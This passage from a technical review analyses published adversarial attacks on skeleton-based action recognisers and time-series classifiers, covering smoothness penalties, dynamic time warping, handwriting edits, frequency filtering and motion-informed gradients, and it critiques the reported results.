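Wang and colleagues recruited 41 participants aged 18 to 37 to test whether people notice SMART's changes. The participants saw motions only from HDM05 and MHAD, because the clean NTU60 recordings already jitter.

A user study tested whether the altered motions kept their true meaning. Participants viewed them and chose between the original label and the one the recogniser now gave. They chose the original in 93.3% of trials (96.4% on MHAD and 86.8% on HDM05). The 2019 version attributes the errors to ambiguous actions. For example, when the attack changed the label from "hopping" to "jumping", some people also chose "jumping".

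Another test compared four versions of the loss, using position alone, position with acceleration, position with bone lengths, or all three. Participants saw two altered versions of a motion side by side and chose the more natural one. They preferred motions made with the full loss, followed by position with acceleration, position alone, and position with bone lengths. Acceleration therefore helped, while bone lengths helped only when acceleration was also included. The study did not compare acceleration with velocity or jerk, so the choice among derivatives is based on the group's own experiments with the attack.

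Where participants preferred attacks using the full loss to those using position alone, the preferred attacks generally displaced the joints more. People accepted larger changes if the acceleration stayed close to the original, which is the best evidence that a position budget is the wrong measure for human motion.

In the strictest test, participants saw the original motion on the left and had to say whether the motion on the right was an altered version of it. They missed 81.9% of the altered motions. Wang and colleagues discarded participants who scored below 80% on pairs of identical motions. This removes people who guess or who see changes everywhere, but it keeps anyone who always answers "no change" and so misses every altered motion. The 81.9% may therefore be too high.

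Wang and colleagues then ran the same test with two other attacks: the sign attack that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had applied to time series, and CIASA, which uses a generative adversarial network to keep poses plausible. They tuned the attacks so that all three changed at least 98% of labels. The table shows how many altered motions went unnoticed.

| Recogniser | SMART | Sign attack | CIASA |
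|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 42% | 37% | 32% |
| ST-GCN | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| 2s-AGCN | 81% | 35% | 49% |

SMART has a clear advantage only against 2s-AGCN. ST-GCN may be so easy to fool that a perturbation of any shape can be too small for people to notice. Against HRNN, viewers noticed most of SMART's changes too. Each experiment used only 30 motions per attack, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

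### Smoothness penalties on time series

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, in *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks*, brought a simpler penalty to time series classifiers. In the form given by Dong and colleagues in their paper on SWAP, the attack adds two terms to its loss, one for the overall size of the perturbation and one for the differences between successive values:

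α·‖δ‖₂ + γ·Σ|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ|

This differs from SMART's penalty by using first differences instead of second differences and absolute values instead of squares. The table shows the effect of these choices for four perturbations. The jump and the ramp both reach 0.1 and stay there.

| Perturbation | Sum of absolute first differences | Sum of squared first differences | Sum of squared second differences |
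|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift of 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One jump of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ramp in ten steps of 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Alternation of ±0.1 over 11 frames | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.44 |

All three measures penalise the sawtooth most. The absolute first difference gives a sudden jump and a gradual ramp the same penalty, while the squared second difference penalises the jump 100 times as much as the ramp. *Classification of arrayCGH data using a fused SVM* (2008) describes applying the absolute first-difference penalty to the weights of a classifier, and notes that it tends to produce long constant stretches. A perturbation kept smooth by this penalty can therefore still look like a series of level steps. That may be acceptable in a meter reading, but in a skeleton recording each step makes the body jerk.

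Requiring smoothness also makes attacks less successful. Dong and colleagues compared several attacks on InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier, across the 128 datasets of the 2018 UCR archive. The underlying gradient attack succeeded in 44.5% of cases, with an average distance of 1.25 from the clean series. Penalising the size of the perturbation reduced the success rate to 37.4% and the distance to 0.63. Penalising its roughness as well lowered the success rate by another five percentage points, to 32.4%, and the distance to 0.57.

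However, the low success rates are partly due to the gradient attack's choice of target, which is a wrong class picked at random. SWAP targets the class that the model already ranks second, and with a penalty on the size of the perturbation it succeeded in 52.3% of cases at a distance of only 0.54. Dong and colleagues did not add the smoothness term to SWAP, so the term's effect with a better target is unknown.

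### Distances that allow for shifts in time

Derivative penalties still compare each frame with the frame at the same position in the other series, so the same gesture made a moment later may differ in every frame. Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches and compresses two series in time to match them as closely as possible before comparing them. It can match one value with several successive values of the other series, but it must keep the values in order and include all of them.

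For series x and z, the algorithm fills in a table from the top left corner:

D(i, j) = (xᵢ − zⱼ)² + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

Each cell contains the cost of the cheapest match between the first i values of x and the first j values of z. The bottom right cell gives the distance between the complete series. Take a clean series 0, 2, 0, 0 with a short pulse, and a copy in which the pulse comes one time step later:

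| Clean ↓ / delayed → | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The optimal warping path matches the first clean value with the first two delayed values, the pulse with the pulse, and the last two clean values with the last delayed value, so the warping distance is zero. The squared Euclidean distance, which compares values at the same time step, is 4 + 4 = 8. If the delayed pulse also rose to 3, the warping distance would be 1 and the squared Euclidean distance would be 13.

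Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, built an attack called DTW-AR on this distance. They proved that any series within a given squared Euclidean distance of the original is also within the same DTW distance. The diagonal path through the table matches each value with the one at the same time step, so its total is exactly the squared Euclidean distance. DTW takes the smallest total over all paths, so its distance can't be larger. The DTW limit also allows some series that the Euclidean limit excludes, such as the delayed pulse. The paper states this for every original series, but when the original is perfectly flat, both limits allow the same series, because shifting it in time doesn't change it.

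Using DTW directly in an attack is slow because the best path can change whenever the series does, so the attack has to fill in the whole table again at each iteration. DTW-AR instead chooses a random path at the start and keeps it. The total distance along any fixed path is an upper limit on the warping distance, because DTW uses the path with the smallest total, so keeping that total low also keeps the warping distance low. For a series of 405 time steps, like those in one of the group's heartbeat datasets, the full table has 164,025 cells, while a path passes through at most 809.

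The attack then runs gradient descent on the sum of two losses. One falls until the model prefers a chosen wrong class by a set margin. The other is

0.5·(cost along the random path) − 0.5·(cost along the diagonal)

The minus sign steers the attack towards examples with a larger Euclidean distance from the clean series, and so towards examples that ordinary methods miss. The algorithm lowers the path cost as far as it can but sets no fixed limit on it.

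Different random paths lead to different adversarial examples for the same series. In tests on five datasets, 96% to 98% of the examples had a warping distance of more than 0.1 from every other example. Belkhouja and colleagues wanted this variety mainly for training more robust models. They also argue that minimising along a random path is equivalent to minimising the true warping distance. Their proof assumes that every term along the path reaches its minimum, which usually won't happen because the attack must also change the label. Measurements on a heartbeat dataset are more convincing, since the best path converged to the random one as the attack ran.

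With full access to a convolutional network, DTW-AR made it assign the chosen wrong class to every series in the five datasets. The adversarial examples transferred to recurrent networks in 65% to 98% of cases and to transformers in 73% to 95%, but some of these figures come from very weak models. On a dataset of atrial fibrillation recordings, the recurrent network classified only 26% of the clean series correctly and the transformer 22%, so changing their predictions there is weak evidence that the attack transfers.

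### Whether the true class survives

Belkhouja and colleagues argue that limiting Euclidean distance allows perturbed series whose true class has changed, and that limiting warping distance is more appropriate. In WISDM, one of their datasets, some series from different classes are within a Euclidean distance of 2 of each other, and FGSM and PGD needed budgets of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series. In a two-dimensional plot of another dataset, the classes separated more clearly under warping distance than under Euclidean distance.

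The paper's theorem limits this argument. If the set of series allowed under DTW contains the whole Euclidean set, it also contains every series in the Euclidean set whose true class has changed. At the same numerical limit, switching to DTW can't remove any of these series and may add more. DTW is safer only if it lets the attack succeed with a smaller limit, so a tester would need to compare the limits at which both attacks reach the same success rate.

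A limit on DTW distance can allow changes that matter to the task. The pulse in 0, 2, 0, 0 lasts one time step and the pulse in 0, 2, 2, 0 lasts two, but the DTW distance between the two series is zero. If the task is to tell short pulses from long ones, an attack can change the correct answer even with a limit of zero. Similarly, a reach performed in half the time passes through the same positions with four times the acceleration. In electricity data, a demand peak at 7 a.m. means something different from the same peak at 7 p.m.

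The group's comparison with a nearest-neighbour classifier supports this concern. The classifier gives each series the label of the training series closest to it in warping distance. On Epilepsy, a dataset with several variables, it was right for only 56% of the series, against 95% for the convolutional network. Its errors show that a small warping distance is not enough to establish that two series share a class. They don't prove that the attack's much smaller changes cross a class boundary, because the closest training series may still be far away.

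Belkhouja and colleagues noticed that when a path strayed far from the diagonal, matching a few time steps of one series with many of the other, the result no longer resembled the original. They therefore excluded the extreme corners of the table from their random paths. A tester can similarly limit how many seconds a path may stray from the diagonal, based on how much delay the task can tolerate. If timing determines the class, the limit should be close to zero, which removes most of the advantage of warping.

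### Editing the timing of handwriting

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) presents AITE, an attack that inserts and deletes points instead of adding noise. It targets recognisers that receive the path of a pen as a sequence of positions. AITE uses Grad-CAM, which estimates which parts of an input contributed most to a model's answer. At each iteration, AITE inserts a new point halfway between two neighbouring points that contributed little and deletes the point that contributed most, so the number of points stays the same. It never deletes the first or last point, and it stops when the label changes or it reaches a maximum number of iterations.

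On handwritten digits, AITE lowered the accuracy of the attacked convolutional network from 98.9% to 25.5%. I-FGSM lowered it to 10.9% and Carlini and Wagner's attack to 0.69%. The order was reversed when the same examples were tested on a transformer that the attack had never used. AITE lowered the transformer's accuracy to 68.8%, I-FGSM to 91.3% and Carlini and Wagner's attack to 97.1%. On a dataset of 3,755 Chinese characters, AITE lowered the transformer's accuracy from 96.3% to 47.9%. AITE and the gradient attacks also exploit different similarities. AITE tended to turn a 2 into a 4, while gradient attacks turned it into a 7.

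To measure visible change, Tamura and colleagues drew the original and altered digits as images and calculated their structural similarity, where 1 means identical. AITE scored 0.746, and the six sign-based attacks scored between 0.518 and 0.577. But the images don't show how fast the pen moved, so the score leaves out much of what AITE changes. A score of 0.746 also means that the digit's shape changed. Deleting points that matter to the model can remove a corner that readers rely on. Tamura and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work.

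Inserting and deleting points can change an object's speed without changing its path. For example, inserting a point between the first two frames of the series 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and deleting the original fourth frame gives 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4. The object still travels along the same line, but it starts at half its original speed and ends at double its original speed. The largest second difference is 1, compared with 0.4 for the sign attack with a budget of 0.1, so the movement is rougher than the sawtooth even though the path looks smooth when drawn. This may be a fair test for a recogniser that depends mostly on the shape of letters, but a skeleton recording edited this way would show a body that suddenly speeds up.

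### High frequencies as a hiding place or a giveaway

Tamura and colleagues describe high-frequency jitter as the main flaw of additive attacks on handwriting, and Wang and colleagues say the same about body motion. But Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, confine perturbations to high frequencies to hide them. They argue that people readily notice a shift in level but mistake fast oscillation for noise.

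SFAttack first finds shapelets, short segments that best distinguish one class from another. It follows the gradient mainly within the shapelet of the class in question and perturbs the rest of the series a tenth as strongly. The steps are proportional to the gradient, not to its sign. SFAttack then applies the discrete cosine transform, which expresses the perturbation as a sum of waves, from a constant level up to very rapid oscillation. It removes the lowest quarter of these frequencies, converts the rest back into a series and rescales it to its previous overall size.

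Gu and colleagues tested SFAttack on heartbeats, gestures and speech sounds, with three classifiers for each. Its success rate averaged 83.1%, compared with 81.3% for PGD and 81.0% for the smooth-gradient attack of Pialla and colleagues. Gu and colleagues also report that its perturbations were about 17.4% smaller. On the heartbeat data with InceptionTime, removing the frequency filter barely changed the success rate, from 82.6% to 82.5%, but more than doubled the low-frequency content, from 2.41 to 5.39.

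So the filter barely weakens the attack, but Gu and colleagues report no test with human viewers to show whether it hides the attack. They use low-frequency content as one of their measures of visibility, and a filter that removes low frequencies will improve that measure whether or not people see any difference. SMART's human study, by contrast, supports the case against jitter in body motion.

Their rule would probably fail on a moving body, because it removes the slow perturbations that add the least acceleration. At 30 frames per second, the filter removes everything below 3.75 oscillations per second. That includes a sway of 1 cm to each side, once per second, which would add only about 0.4 m/s² to a joint's acceleration. At the lowest frequency the filter keeps, the same 1 cm adds 5.3 m/s², three times the peak acceleration of the clean reach for a cup. The alternating perturbation,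 which adds 36 m/s², passes through almost unchanged.

The type of data could explain much of the disagreement. Speech already contains fast oscillations that can mask small added ones, while a hand's position changes too slowly to mask them. Viewers also see the data in different forms. On a plot, a level shift moves a curve away from its baseline, but in an animation the same shift places a person 1 cm further to the left, which nobody would notice without a reference point.

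The suitable frequencies for a perturbation also depend on which physical quantity the sensor records. The gesture dataset that Gu and colleagues used contains accelerometer readings, not positions. If readings arrive 30 times per second, an alternating change of 1 m/s² corresponds to a movement of about 0.3 mm, which is easily mistaken for sensor noise. A constant change of 1 m/s² would imply that the hand had drifted by half a metre after one second. It therefore makes physical sense to keep perturbations at high frequencies for accelerometer data and at low frequencies for positions.

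The rule is disputed even for ordinary time series. *Fre-CW* (2025), which presents an attack on forecasting models, warns that high-frequency perturbations can expose an attack by disrupting the smoothness or regular cycles of a series. A limit on frequency also does little to limit a perturbation's size at any one moment. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) points out that small changes to a few frequencies can add up to a large spike in time, so its attack also rescales each perturbation to stay within an ordinary limit on size.

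A tester can measure how strong each frequency is in clean recordings and keep the perturbation well below that level, rather than choosing a frequency band in advance. This would restrict the attack to slow changes on a smooth motion but allow fast ones on a noisy signal.

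## Putting a model of motion into the attack gradient

While SMART and the warping attacks keep the raw gradient and change how they measure the result, Lu and colleagues change the gradient itself. Before each sign step, they take the gradients of the next one or two frames, weight them using a dynamics model (a rule that predicts each frame from earlier ones), and add them to the current frame's gradient. The attack still limits the change to each coordinate separately, and the extra computation is a few multiplications per coordinate.

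Lu and colleagues developed this motion-informed gradient for an attack that has neither labels nor access to the recogniser. They argue that without a known class boundary, following the raw gradient takes larger perturbations to change a label and pulls the motion far off the motion manifold. The way bodies move determines the shape of that manifold, so they expect a gradient that includes a model of movement to keep the motion closer to it.

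### Looking one or two frames ahead

Suppose that a linear model predicts each frame from the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = Aₜ₊₁xₜ + Bₜ₊₁

Here xₜ is the list of all joint coordinates in frame t, Aₜ₊₁ is a matrix and Bₜ₊₁ is a list of constants. If frame t moves by a small amount d, the model predicts that frame t + 1 will move by Aₜ₊₁d. The loss then changes by gₜ·d because of frame t itself and by gₜ₊₁·Aₜ₊₁d because of the frame that follows it. Adding the two effects gives the first-order motion-informed gradient:

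g′ₜ = gₜ + Aₜ₊₁ᵀgₜ₊₁

The transpose, marked ᵀ, assigns the effect on frame t + 1 to the coordinates of frame t that caused it. The last frame has no successor, so it keeps its raw gradient. If A is zero, the frames are unrelated and g′ is the raw gradient everywhere. If A is 1, the next frame moves as far as the current one, and g′ is the sum of the two frames' gradients.

A second-order model uses the two previous frames:

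xₜ₊₂ = Cₜ₊₂xₜ₊₁ + Dₜ₊₂xₜ + Eₜ₊₂

Two positions determine a velocity, so this model can describe an object that keeps its speed. Its next position is twice the current one minus the previous one, which means C = 2 and D = −1. If frame t moves by d, frame t + 1 moves by Cₜ₊₁d. Frame t + 2 moves by Dₜ₊₂d directly and by another Cₜ₊₂Cₜ₊₁d because frame t + 1 has moved. The second-order gradient is therefore

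g″ₜ = gₜ + Cₜ₊₁ᵀgₜ₊₁ + (Dₜ₊₂ + Cₜ₊₂Cₜ₊₁)ᵀgₜ₊₂

where the two primes mark the order of the model, not a derivative. At constant speed, the three gradients have weights of 1, 2 and 3. The weights increase because moving one frame forward while the frame before it stays put implies a higher speed, and an object that keeps this higher speed gets further ahead with every frame.

### Fitting the coefficients to a single clip

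A kick and the step that follows it have different dynamics, so one fixed A won't describe a whole clip. Lu and colleagues therefore use a time-varying autoregressive model (TV-AR), whose coefficients change from frame to frame. In animation, *Realtime style transfer for unlabeled heterogeneous human motion*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, had already combined many local autoregressive models to change the style of a movement. For the time-varying version, Lu and colleagues cite *Changing dynamics* (Bringmann, Hamaker and colleagues, 2017), which developed its method for psychological data and applied it to daily mood ratings from a simulated 520-day mission to Mars.

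For one coordinate, the first-order model is xₜ = aₜxₜ₋₁ + bₜ plus random error. A 70-frame clip provides 69 such equations, but they contain 138 unknowns, an a and a b for each. *Probabilistic early warning signals*, which uses a similar model, notes that it has too many degrees of freedom to identify without regularisation. Bringmann and colleagues solve this by requiring a and b to be smooth curves. Each curve is a weighted sum of a few fixed shapes, ten by default, so the fit has to find 20 weights instead of 138 separate values. It chooses the weights that minimise

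Σ(xₜ − aₜxₜ₋₁ − bₜ)² + (penalty for curvature in a) + (penalty for curvature in b)

Each penalty is the integral of the squared second derivative of the curve, multiplied by a constant. A larger constant makes the curve straighter. Generalised cross-validation sets the constants by estimating how well the model would predict values left out of the fit.

A close fit does not guarantee a meaningful A. The five-frame series 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 fits perfectly with a = 1 and b = 1, since each value is the previous one plus 1. It fits just as well with a = 0 and a b that rises by 1 per frame. Both versions of b are straight lines, so the curvature penalty is the same for each. But the motion-informed gradient is a sum over two frames in the first case and the raw gradient in the second. Real recordings contain curves and noise that help to separate the two coefficients, but either coefficient can still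 account for slow movement. Lu and colleagues support their model with plots of fitted and recorded positions, which show how well it predicts positions, but the attack uses only the coefficients.

Bringmann and colleagues also state conditions that skeleton clips may not meet. Their model works well with at least 100 time points and no abrupt changes, but a 70-frame clip is too short, and a foot hitting the floor changes the dynamics suddenly. In simulations, the method generally smoothed over sudden changes, though it recovered a large one quite well with 1,000 time points. The model also assumes that a stays strictly between −1 and 1, which excludes a = 1, the simplest description of steady movement.

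Lu and colleagues fit each coordinate separately, which makes A a diagonal matrix with 75 coefficients per frame instead of 5,625. As a result, the elbow's gradient in the next frame has no influence on the wrist's gradient in the current one. By contrast, *A Tutorial on Estimating Time-Varying Vector Autoregressive Models* (2017) covers multivariate models, in which the past of one variable can help predict another. Lu and colleagues call their gradient "skeleton-motion-informed", but their dynamics model does not represent the bones that link the joints. Any connection between joints comes from the network through the raw gradient.

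They also report that the first-order model fitted the recordings better than the second-order one. This is odd because the second-order model becomes the first-order one when D is zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well. The difference probably comes from the fitting procedure, not from how people move.

### The modified attack

The motion-informed gradient replaces the raw gradient in I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. The attack first fits the TV-AR model to the clean clip and stores its coefficients. Each iteration uses these coefficients to combine every frame's raw gradient with those of the next one or two frames. I-FGSM then takes the sign of the result, while MI-FGSM normalises it as usual and adds it to the running sum.

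The published algorithm requires the result to stay within the budget but does not list the clipping step, so anyone reimplementing the algorithm has to add that step. The coefficients still describe the clean motion after 400 iterations have altered the clip. Lu and colleagues name the four variants S₁I-FGSM, S₂I-FGSM, S₁MI-FGSM and S₂MI-FGSM, where the subscript is the order of the dynamics model.

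Take the five-frame series again, with its first gradient, A = 1 and a single step of 0.1:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean series | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Raw gradient | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| First-order gradient | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Series after the raw sign step | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Series after the first-order step | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

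Only frame 2 differs. Its own gradient is weakly negative, but frame 3's is strongly positive, so the sum is positive and frame 2 moves up with its neighbours. The second differences change from 0.4, −0.4 and 0.4 to 0, −0.2 and 0.4. The object keeps its speed over the first three frames, and the irregularity remains only around frame 4. The linearised loss rises by 0.07 instead of 0.09 because frame 2 moves against its own gradient.

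The constant-speed model, with C = 2 and D = −1, describes this series just as well but produces a rougher attack. Its second-order gradient is 0.9, −0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, so frames 1, 3 and 5 move up, frame 2 moves down and frame 4 doesn't move. The second differences are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, and the linearised loss again rises by 0.07. A more realistic motion model therefore doesn't necessarily produce a smoother perturbation.

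### Where the derivation falls short

If frame t + 1 follows frame t, then frame t + 2 follows frame t + 1, and so on to the end of the clip. The first-order formula stops after one frame. The complete version works backwards from the last frame, where λ equals the raw gradient:

λₜ = gₜ + Aₜ₊₁ᵀλₜ₊₁

This is backpropagation through the dynamics model, and it takes no more computation than the truncated formula. With A = 0.9, a gradient ten frames ahead has a weight of 0.35, but a weight of zero in the truncated formula. In the five-frame example, λ is 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. These values have the same signs as the truncated gradient, so the step is the same.

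They do not always match, and the truncated formula can even lower the loss. For example, with A = 1 and a four-frame gradient of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.35, the first-order gradient is −0.1, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.35, so the first three frames move against their own gradients. Multiplying the sign of each frame's step by its raw gradient and summing gives −0.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.35 = −0.25. A step of 0.1 therefore lowers the linearised loss by 0.025, while a raw sign step of the same size would raise it by 0.095.

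The full recursion avoids this problem. Here λ is −0.15, −0.25, −0.05 and −0.35, so all four frames move down and the linearised loss rises by 0.015. More generally, when A is diagonal and all its coefficients lie between −1 and 1, a sign step along λ can never lower the linearised loss. For a single coordinate, gₜ = λₜ − Aₜ₊₁λₜ₊₁, so

Σ gₜ·sign(λₜ) ≥ Σ|λₜ| − Σ|Aₜ₊₁||λₜ₊₁| ≥ |λ₁|

The last inequality holds because the second sum starts at λ₂ and its weights are at most 1. Lu and colleagues do not report an experiment with the full recursion, so its effect on success rates is unknown.

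Even with the full recursion, the altered motion may not obey the dynamics model, because the sign step still treats every coordinate separately. In the five-frame example with A = 1, a change that followed the model would persist, so if frame 3 moved up by 0.1, frame 4 should move up too. Instead, frame 4 moves down, and the second difference there reaches 0.4, the most that a budget of 0.1 allows.

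With A = 1, the first-order formula smooths the gradient: neighbouring entries reinforce each other if they have the same sign and partly cancel if they don't. But the sign function discards the size of the result, which makes the attack very sensitive to A. If the raw gradient alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, then A = 0.9 shrinks every entry but the last to 0.01 or −0.01. The signs stay the same, so the attack produces the same sawtooth as it would without the filter. With A = 1, every entry except the last is zero and those frames don't move. With A = 1.1, all signs but the last reverse, and the attack lowers the loss. Small errors in the fitted coefficients could therefore change the attack substantially wherever the gradient alternates.

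An attack that followed the dynamics would use λ to choose a small disturbance at each frame, then run the model forward to compute the later frames. The linearised loss would then rise by the size of the disturbance times the sum of the absolute entries of λ, which cannot be negative. In the four-frame example, a downward disturbance of 0.025 per frame adds up to shifts of −0.025, −0.05, −0.075 and −0.1 and raises the linearised loss by 0.02. Lu and colleagues send only the gradient back through the model, whereas Schumann and colleagues perturb a car's acceleration and curvature and run those perturbations forward through the model.

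### An attack with no labels and no access to the model

To compute a loss without the recogniser or any labels, Lu and colleagues use an encoder, a network that turns each clip into a list of features. They train it by contrastive learning, which requires no labels. For each clip, they create two altered copies. They crop both in time and stretch them back to a fixed length, which changes the speed. They then either shear the whole body, as if the camera had moved, or displace some of its joints. Training pulls the features of the two copies together and pushes them away from those of other clips:

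−log[exp(q·k/τ) / (exp(q·k/τ) + Σ exp(q·Fₙ/τ))]

Here q and k are the features of the two copies, Fₙ are the features of other clips, and τ = 0.07 controls how strongly training concentrates on the most similar ones. The encoder uses the architecture of AGCN, a graph network that is also one of the recognisers under attack. Training takes 450 passes through the data.

The attack then maximises a loss that compares the altered clip s with its clean version s̃ and with a set of dissimilar examples s̃ⱼ:

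J = −sim(s, s̃) + log Σⱼ exp(sim(s, s̃ⱼ))

where sim is the cosine similarity of the encoder's features. J rises as the motion becomes less like its original and more like the dissimilar examples. Unlike the losses that give I-FGSM no gradient at the clean input, this one lets the attack start there. The similarity to the clean version is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero, but the other term still supplies a direction.

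To find dissimilar examples without labels, Lu and colleagues group the clips into 120 clusters with k-means. They discard the ten clusters closest to the clip under attack, because these may contain the same action, and use the centres of the other 110. On NTU60, this selection raised the success rate of second-order MI-FGSM from 31.5% to 36.6% against js-AGCN, the version of AGCN that receives only joint positions, and from 11.1% to 14.1% against MS-G3D, another graph network.

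In the main experiments, the encoder learned from the same unlabelled test clips that the attack later altered. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the results. When Lu and colleagues trained the encoder on clips from the training set instead, the second-order attack changed more of js-AGCN's labels, 35.30% compared with 30.87%.

### How often the recogniser's answer changed

Lu and colleagues attacked five recognisers, one of them in two versions, on HDM05, NTU60 and NTU120. Each attack ran for 400 iterations with budgets of 0.006, 0.008 and 0.01. The table gives the share of labels that changed on NTU60 with the largest budget.

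| Recogniser | I-FGSM, raw | I-FGSM, second-order | MI-FGSM, raw | MI-FGSM, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| js-AGCN | 26.05% | 30.87% | 30.68% | 36.58% |
| 2s-AGCN | 13.94% | 16.45% | 16.47% | 19.31% |
| ST-GCN | 9.55% | 9.96% | 11.11% | 11.56% |
| MS-G3D | 10.57% | 11.69% | 11.76% | 14.11% |
| SGN | 34.09% | 35.23% | 38.49% | 38.81% |
| AS-GCN | 13.92% | 14.67% | 15.95% | 17.75% |

The second-order gradient helped in every case. The gains were largest against js-AGCN, at 4.8 and 5.9 percentage points, and were less than half a point against ST-GCN. The js-AGCN gains may be the largest partly because that model shares its architecture with the encoder. On average over the six recognisers, the second-order gradient added 1.8 points to I-FGSM, while momentum alone added 2.7.

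Across all datasets, budgets and recognisers, the second-order gradient did better than the raw gradient in 105 of 108 comparisons and tied in the other three. The first-order gradient did worse than the raw gradient in three cases, all on NTU120. The six success rates against 2s-AGCN at the smallest budget are identical for NTU60 and NTU120, which suggests a copying error.

The size of the smaller gains is less certain. Ordinary I-FGSM changed 27.84% of js-AGCN's labels in a supplementary test on NTU60, but 26.05% in the main results, with apparently the same settings. That 1.8-point difference is larger than the second-order gain for I-FGSM against four of the six recognisers. Nearly all the percentages on HDM05 are multiples of 1/528, which suggests a test set of 528 clips. On that set, the second-order gradient's improvement over raw MI-FGSM against MS-G3D, from 53.03% to 53.41%, would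 be two clips.

The results also don't show that the fitted dynamics cause the gain. The second-order gradient usually beat the first-order one, although the second-order model fitted the recordings less well. Adding up gradients over more frames may help whatever the weights are. A tester could check this by replacing the fitted coefficients with fixed ones, such as an unweighted sum of the gradients of neighbouring frames. Lu and colleagues do not report this comparison, or one with random perturbations of the same size.

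They do compare their approach with a no-box attack designed for images, which changed 11.64% of js-AGCN's labels even though it used more information. They attribute its weakness to its lack of motion dynamics. But the 26.05% they report for their own method comes from I-FGSM with the raw gradient, so the advantage must come from something else, most likely the contrastive encoder and its loss.

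The success of an attack without labels or model access depends heavily on the target. Second-order MI-FGSM changed 38.81% of SGN's labels on NTU60 but only 3.59% on HDM05. Against MS-G3D, it was less successful on NTU60 (14.11%) than on HDM05 (53.41%). Lu and colleagues do not establish why. An attack that used SMART and labelled data on js-AGCN transferred to MS-G3D much more often (35.23% on NTU60 and 86.95% on HDM05), but it was weaker than second-order MI-FGSM against SGN on NTU60 (26.03%). In *TASAR*, Diao, Wu and colleagues (2024) later built the TV-AR gradient into an attack designed for transfer, after finding the earlier no-box attack ineffective in that setting.

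### How far the motions departed from the originals

To compare visible change, Lu and colleagues define a perceptual deviation, Δp, as the sum of three average differences between the clean and altered clips:

Δp = (1/MT)·Σ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + (1/MT)·Σ‖b̂ − b‖₂ + (1/MTJ)·Σ‖x̂″ − x″‖₂

The terms measure joint positions, bone lengths b and accelerations x″ over M clips with T frames and J joints. With a budget of 0.01 on NTU60, the deviation of I-FGSM fell from 95.87 with the raw gradient to 84.63 with the first-order gradient and 65.60 with the second-order one, a 32% drop overall. For MI-FGSM, it fell from 131.77 to 90.93. Momentum alone had the opposite effect to the dynamics model, increasing deviation by 37%.

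This makes comparisons at equal budgets unfair to the second-order gradient, which succeeds with less visible change. The next table pairs attacks on NTU60 that have nearly the same deviation.

| Attack | Budget | Deviation | js-AGCN | ST-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, raw | 0.008 | 68.56 | 22.84% | 7.87% |
| I-FGSM, second-order | 0.01 | 65.60 | 30.87% | 9.96% |
| MI-FGSM, raw | 0.008 | 90.44 | 25.70% | 8.84% |
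| MI-FGSM, second-order | 0.01 | 90.93 | 36.58% | 11.56% |

At similar deviation, the gain is 8 to 11 points against js-AGCN, and even against ST-GCN it is 2 to 3. This is the best argument for the motion-informed gradient, but it depends on whether Δp measures what people notice. The published values are too large for the printed formula. If no coordinate moves by more than 0.01, the formula gives at most about 13 at 30 frames per second, even with acceleration expressed per second squared. Lu and colleagues must have used a scale they don't state, so the relative weight of the three terms is unknown. If acceleration dominates, the drop mostly confirms that a smoothed gradient produces smoother changes.

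In Lu and colleagues' example poses, MI-FGSM bent the spine into a zigzag, I-FGSM slightly displaced the neck and head, and second-order I-FGSM looked the most natural. They did not test this with human viewers. A small Δp cannot replace such a test if, as Chang and colleagues point out, a motion close to a natural one may still be unnatural.

The motion-informed gradient offers little extra success to a developer with full access to the model. When Lu and colleagues used it inside SMART, all versions fooled the attacked model about equally often. The second-order gradient reduced the deviation of I-FGSM from 2.39 to 1.69 against MS-G3D and from 1.52 to 1.25 against 2s-AGCN, but only from 1.13 to 1.10 against ST-GCN. When added to an attack with momentum, it increased the deviation against two of the three models, from 2.46 to 3.02 for MS-G3D and from 1.18 to 1.47 for ST-GCN. Lu and colleagues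 attribute the increase to the extra iterations this combination needed to change the label, at which point SMART stops.

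## Attacking an unseen model through a substitute

An outsider who cannot inspect a recogniser, or send it thousands of queries, can attack a surrogate and hope that the resulting examples transfer. With skeleton recognisers they often don't. Lu and colleagues ran SMART on three graph networks trained on NTU60 and passed the adversarial examples made on each network to the other two. They tried SMART with four different gradients, all with a budget of 0.01. Few of the examples fooled another network:

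| Surrogate → target | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | I-FGSM, second-order | MI-FGSM, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s-AGCN → ST-GCN | 2.10% | 2.10% | 3.00% | 3.01% |
| 2s-AGCN → MS-G3D | 2.58% | 2.59% | 2.90% | 2.97% |
| ST-GCN → 2s-AGCN | 2.20% | 2.34% | 2.44% | 2.64% |
| ST-GCN → MS-G3D | 2.00% | 2.10% | 2.63% | 2.92% |
| MS-G3D → ST-GCN | 1.71% | 1.69% | 2.65% | 2.67% |
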